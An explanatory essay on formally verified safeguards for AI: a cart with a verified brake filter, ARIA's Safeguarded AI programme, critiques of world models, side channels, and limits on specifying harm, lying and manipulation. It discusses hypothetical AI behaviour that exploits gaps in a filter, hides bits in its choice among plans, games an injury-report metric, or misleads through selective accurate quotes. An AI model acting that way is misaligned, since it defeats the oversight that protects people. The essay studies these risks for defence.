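*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models could write both code and a proof that the code meets a formal specification, using a collection of 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust), and 27% of those in Lean. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better. The benchmark starts from a formal specification, so it does not test whether the specification describes what anyone wanted.

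Experts get specifications wrong as well. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard, and the third was in a correctness proof. This is one side's account of a public dispute. ML-KEM at least has an official text that people can compare with the formal specification. Without such a text, meaning can get lost between what someone wants, what they say they want, and what someone else writes in Lean, according to a comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*.

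### A cart with a verified brake

An AI that moves things needs a world model. For example, an AI might drive a warehouse cart towards a wall, with the specification that the cart must not crash into it. Once a second, the AI proposes an acceleration for the next second, and a filter between the AI and the motor either passes it on or brakes instead.

Under the world model's assumptions, the cart carries out the commands it receives, and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. A cart moving at speed v can then stop within v²/4 metres. The filter passes a proposal only if the distance d to the wall will still be at least v²/4 one second later.

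Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and needs 4 metres to stop. The AI proposes keeping the same speed for the next second. That would leave the cart 6 metres from the wall, still needing 4 to stop, so the filter allows it. When the AI proposes the same again, the cart would end up 2 metres from the wall and need 4 to stop, so the filter brakes instead, and the cart stops 2 metres from the wall.

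The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/4. It holds at the start, and the filter's test ensures that it still holds after any accepted proposal. Braking also preserves it, because d and v²/4 shrink by the same amount at the minimum braking force, and stronger braking leaves more room. The cart can therefore reach the wall only at speed zero. As with the filter around a model's outputs, the proof covers any AI, including one that is trying to crash the cart.

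Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a design of this kind, called black-box simplex. It requires proving only that a simple backup controller could still take over after the next step or two, not that the AI's plans are safe for hours ahead.

The same method can deal with people without predicting what they will do. Suppose a person can walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The cart takes at most v/2 seconds to stop, and in that time the person can come v metres closer. If the filter always keeps a gap of at least v²/4 + v, which is 8 metres at 4 metres per second, the cart will never touch the person while it is moving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities that the proof must cover in full. However, the cart will often brake for people who were about to walk away.

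If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the cart in the example would hit the wall at 2 metres per second, even though the theorem about the model would still be true. The cart also has to locate people, probably with a neural network that processes camera images. No one can define exactly what a person looks like in pixels. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out about self-driving cars, the specification doesn't need such a definition, because it can refer to positions on the road. But the proof must then assume a limit on the network's errors, and somebody has to establish that limit.

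### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally planned to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries from behind verified filters, which it called gatekeepers. It hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through such gatekeepers.

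ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme shortly before applications closed, and announced a change of course in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the specialised machine learning to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

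ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and this proved wrong. That weakens the case for gatekeepers, since anyone who can download a model can run it without one. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In her programme thesis of May 2026, she accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

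The programme is due to end in 2027. Its current call for proposals invites some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. In August, ARIA expected to fund only a small number of projects this way. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Tegmark's group has a similar aim. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark said his group was verifying the messaging app Signal.

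ARIA's programme will now test its ideas mainly on software, where specifications are easiest to write. The reason for the change was not that physical guarantees had failed, and the physical projects ARIA had already funded will run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of these projects have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Some of the money therefore goes to tools that help people inspect these, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft specification would allow.

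### How accurate the world model must be

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

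Dickson thinks nobody can build an adequate model for the most serious threats. His main example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

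Ammann answers that a guarantee does not require an exact prediction; the cart's filter, for example, needed only a minimum braking force. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but a test can be sound even if it rejects harmless things.

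This is a good reply to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but the scheme still needs a complete list of surface proteins and reliable limits on how proteins interact. Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much simpler specification, which would forbid the machine to make certain known pathogens. A program can check an order against a list of sequences, so engineers could prove that the machine never makes anything on the list. That might stop someone from ordering smallpox, but it would not stop the machine from making a new virus designed by an AI, which was the threat in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario.

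Omohundro defended the larger ambition in a comment on Dickson's essay, arguing that physicists already have a complete theory of the matter and forces in everyday life, so engineers can base their models on it. But as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. That also depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to measure.

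Another reply is to include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and almost zero for a year. Ammann therefore favours guarantees that cover short periods, together with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup system if they differ.

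The formula is correct, but someone has to estimate ε. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no more than one in a million would take about three million trial steps without an error. Those trials would also measure how often the model fails only in the situations that happened to arise. An AI that searches for the most profitable plan the filter will accept may end up in situations where the model is wrong, because that is where the filter accepts plans it should reject. The guarantee therefore rests partly on tests, which its supporters consider inadequate on their own.

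Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. However, the AI needs only one plan that works, and it can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to set limits on the effects of every plan it accepts.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with the cart, because a technician who knows that the proof assumes a certain braking force can test the brakes every morning. There is no such definite test for an assumption about all the ways DNA can harm people.

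Dickson's criticism is more damaging to Tegmark and Omohundro, who call mathematical proof the only absolutely trustworthy information, than to Ammann, who denies promising "100% safety". Dickson agrees that verification will make cars and drones safer, and expects it to work by checking approximate models as the vehicle moves, which is close to what Ammann describes. Dickson and Ammann disagree mainly about how far the method can go beyond such cases.

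### Physical attacks and side channels

A proof about a design does not establish that a particular machine follows it. Dickson asks how a buyer could rule out a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect without taking the machine apart. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot even tell which system is answering. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among the problems still to solve. Ideally, they would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, which would require far more from the world model than any proof about the device's software.

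A system can meet its specification and still leak secrets. For example, a password check might compare letters one at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, so it meets any specification that covers only its answers. But an attacker who measures how long the check takes can work out the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, compared with about 209 billion possible passwords.

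Engineers can fix this by adding running time to the specification and making the program compare all eight letters every time. An attacker might then measure power consumption or radio emissions instead. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading the same rows over and over can change bits in neighbouring rows, although proofs about software usually assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Engineers can add such an effect to the model once someone has discovered it, but no proof shows that the model includes every effect an attacker could use.

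### Which requirements people can state exactly

Some requirements for AI systems are already stated exactly, and engineers can list the assumptions a proof of them needs. Nobody has stated the others precisely enough to prove that a system meets them.

| Requirement | Exact statement? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A program never accesses memory outside its allotted area | yes | the compiler and hardware work as described |
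| Secret data never affects public outputs | yes, for listed channels | the list of channels is complete |
| A robot arm never exceeds a given speed | yes | the motors and sensors stay within stated limits |
| A moving cart never touches a person | yes, in terms of positions | the brakes work, and the cart detects people in time |
| An AI never harms anyone | no | |
| An AI never lies | only for narrow cases | |
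| An AI never manipulates anyone | no | |

Even for ordinary software, what a program does is much easier to specify than what it causes elsewhere. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the same program's normal messages will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet would be much harder, because the proof would have to account for all the other software that the messages might reach.

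Harm is even harder to specify, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attempts at a formal definition but call the concept vague. Developers can replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of injuries that workers report. But an AI that is good at meeting targets might lower that number by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

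Ammann replies that a specification can list states that a particular system must not enter, such as an overloaded power line in an electrical grid, without defining everything people value. This works where engineers understand the system well and can say in advance what a disaster would look like. Ammann names electrical grids and supply chains as suitable, but concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

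Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specification are fundamental as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Like the other hardness results, this concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out proofs about an overloaded power line. The difficulty with harm arises before verification begins, because there is no agreed statement of it for a verifier to check.

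Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false. Proving that an AI never lies would require a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights, which nobody has. Some narrow rules can be enforced without access to its beliefs. For example, a filter could let an AI report that a program passed its tests only if the test log shows that it did, or attribute a quotation to a document only if the words appear there. These rules are exact and useful, but an AI could obey them and still mislead people by choosing which accurate quotations to show. Dickson makes a similar point about genuine photographs presented out of context.

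Manipulation depends on what happens in another person's mind. Ammann hopes that guaranteed safe AI will help to contain systems able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asks how anyone could construct a sound over-estimate of human psychology. One could assume that a person might do anything after reading anything, but then no message would count as safe. The cart's filter could allow for every possible movement because there is a limit to how fast people can walk, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on how strongly words can influence them.

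Ammann suggests limiting what the AI can choose to say. Suppose an AI plans delivery routes, and 1,024 plans are equally good. By choosing among them, it could send ten bits of hidden information to someone who knows the code. To prevent this, the specification can require the plan that comes first alphabetically, along with a proof that the AI's answer is that plan. The AI can then only give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

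This guarantee needs no theory of psychology, but it works only for questions with a single correct answer that a program can check. Advice, conversation and most writing have no such answer, so people who want AI for those purposes will need other evidence that it is not manipulating them.
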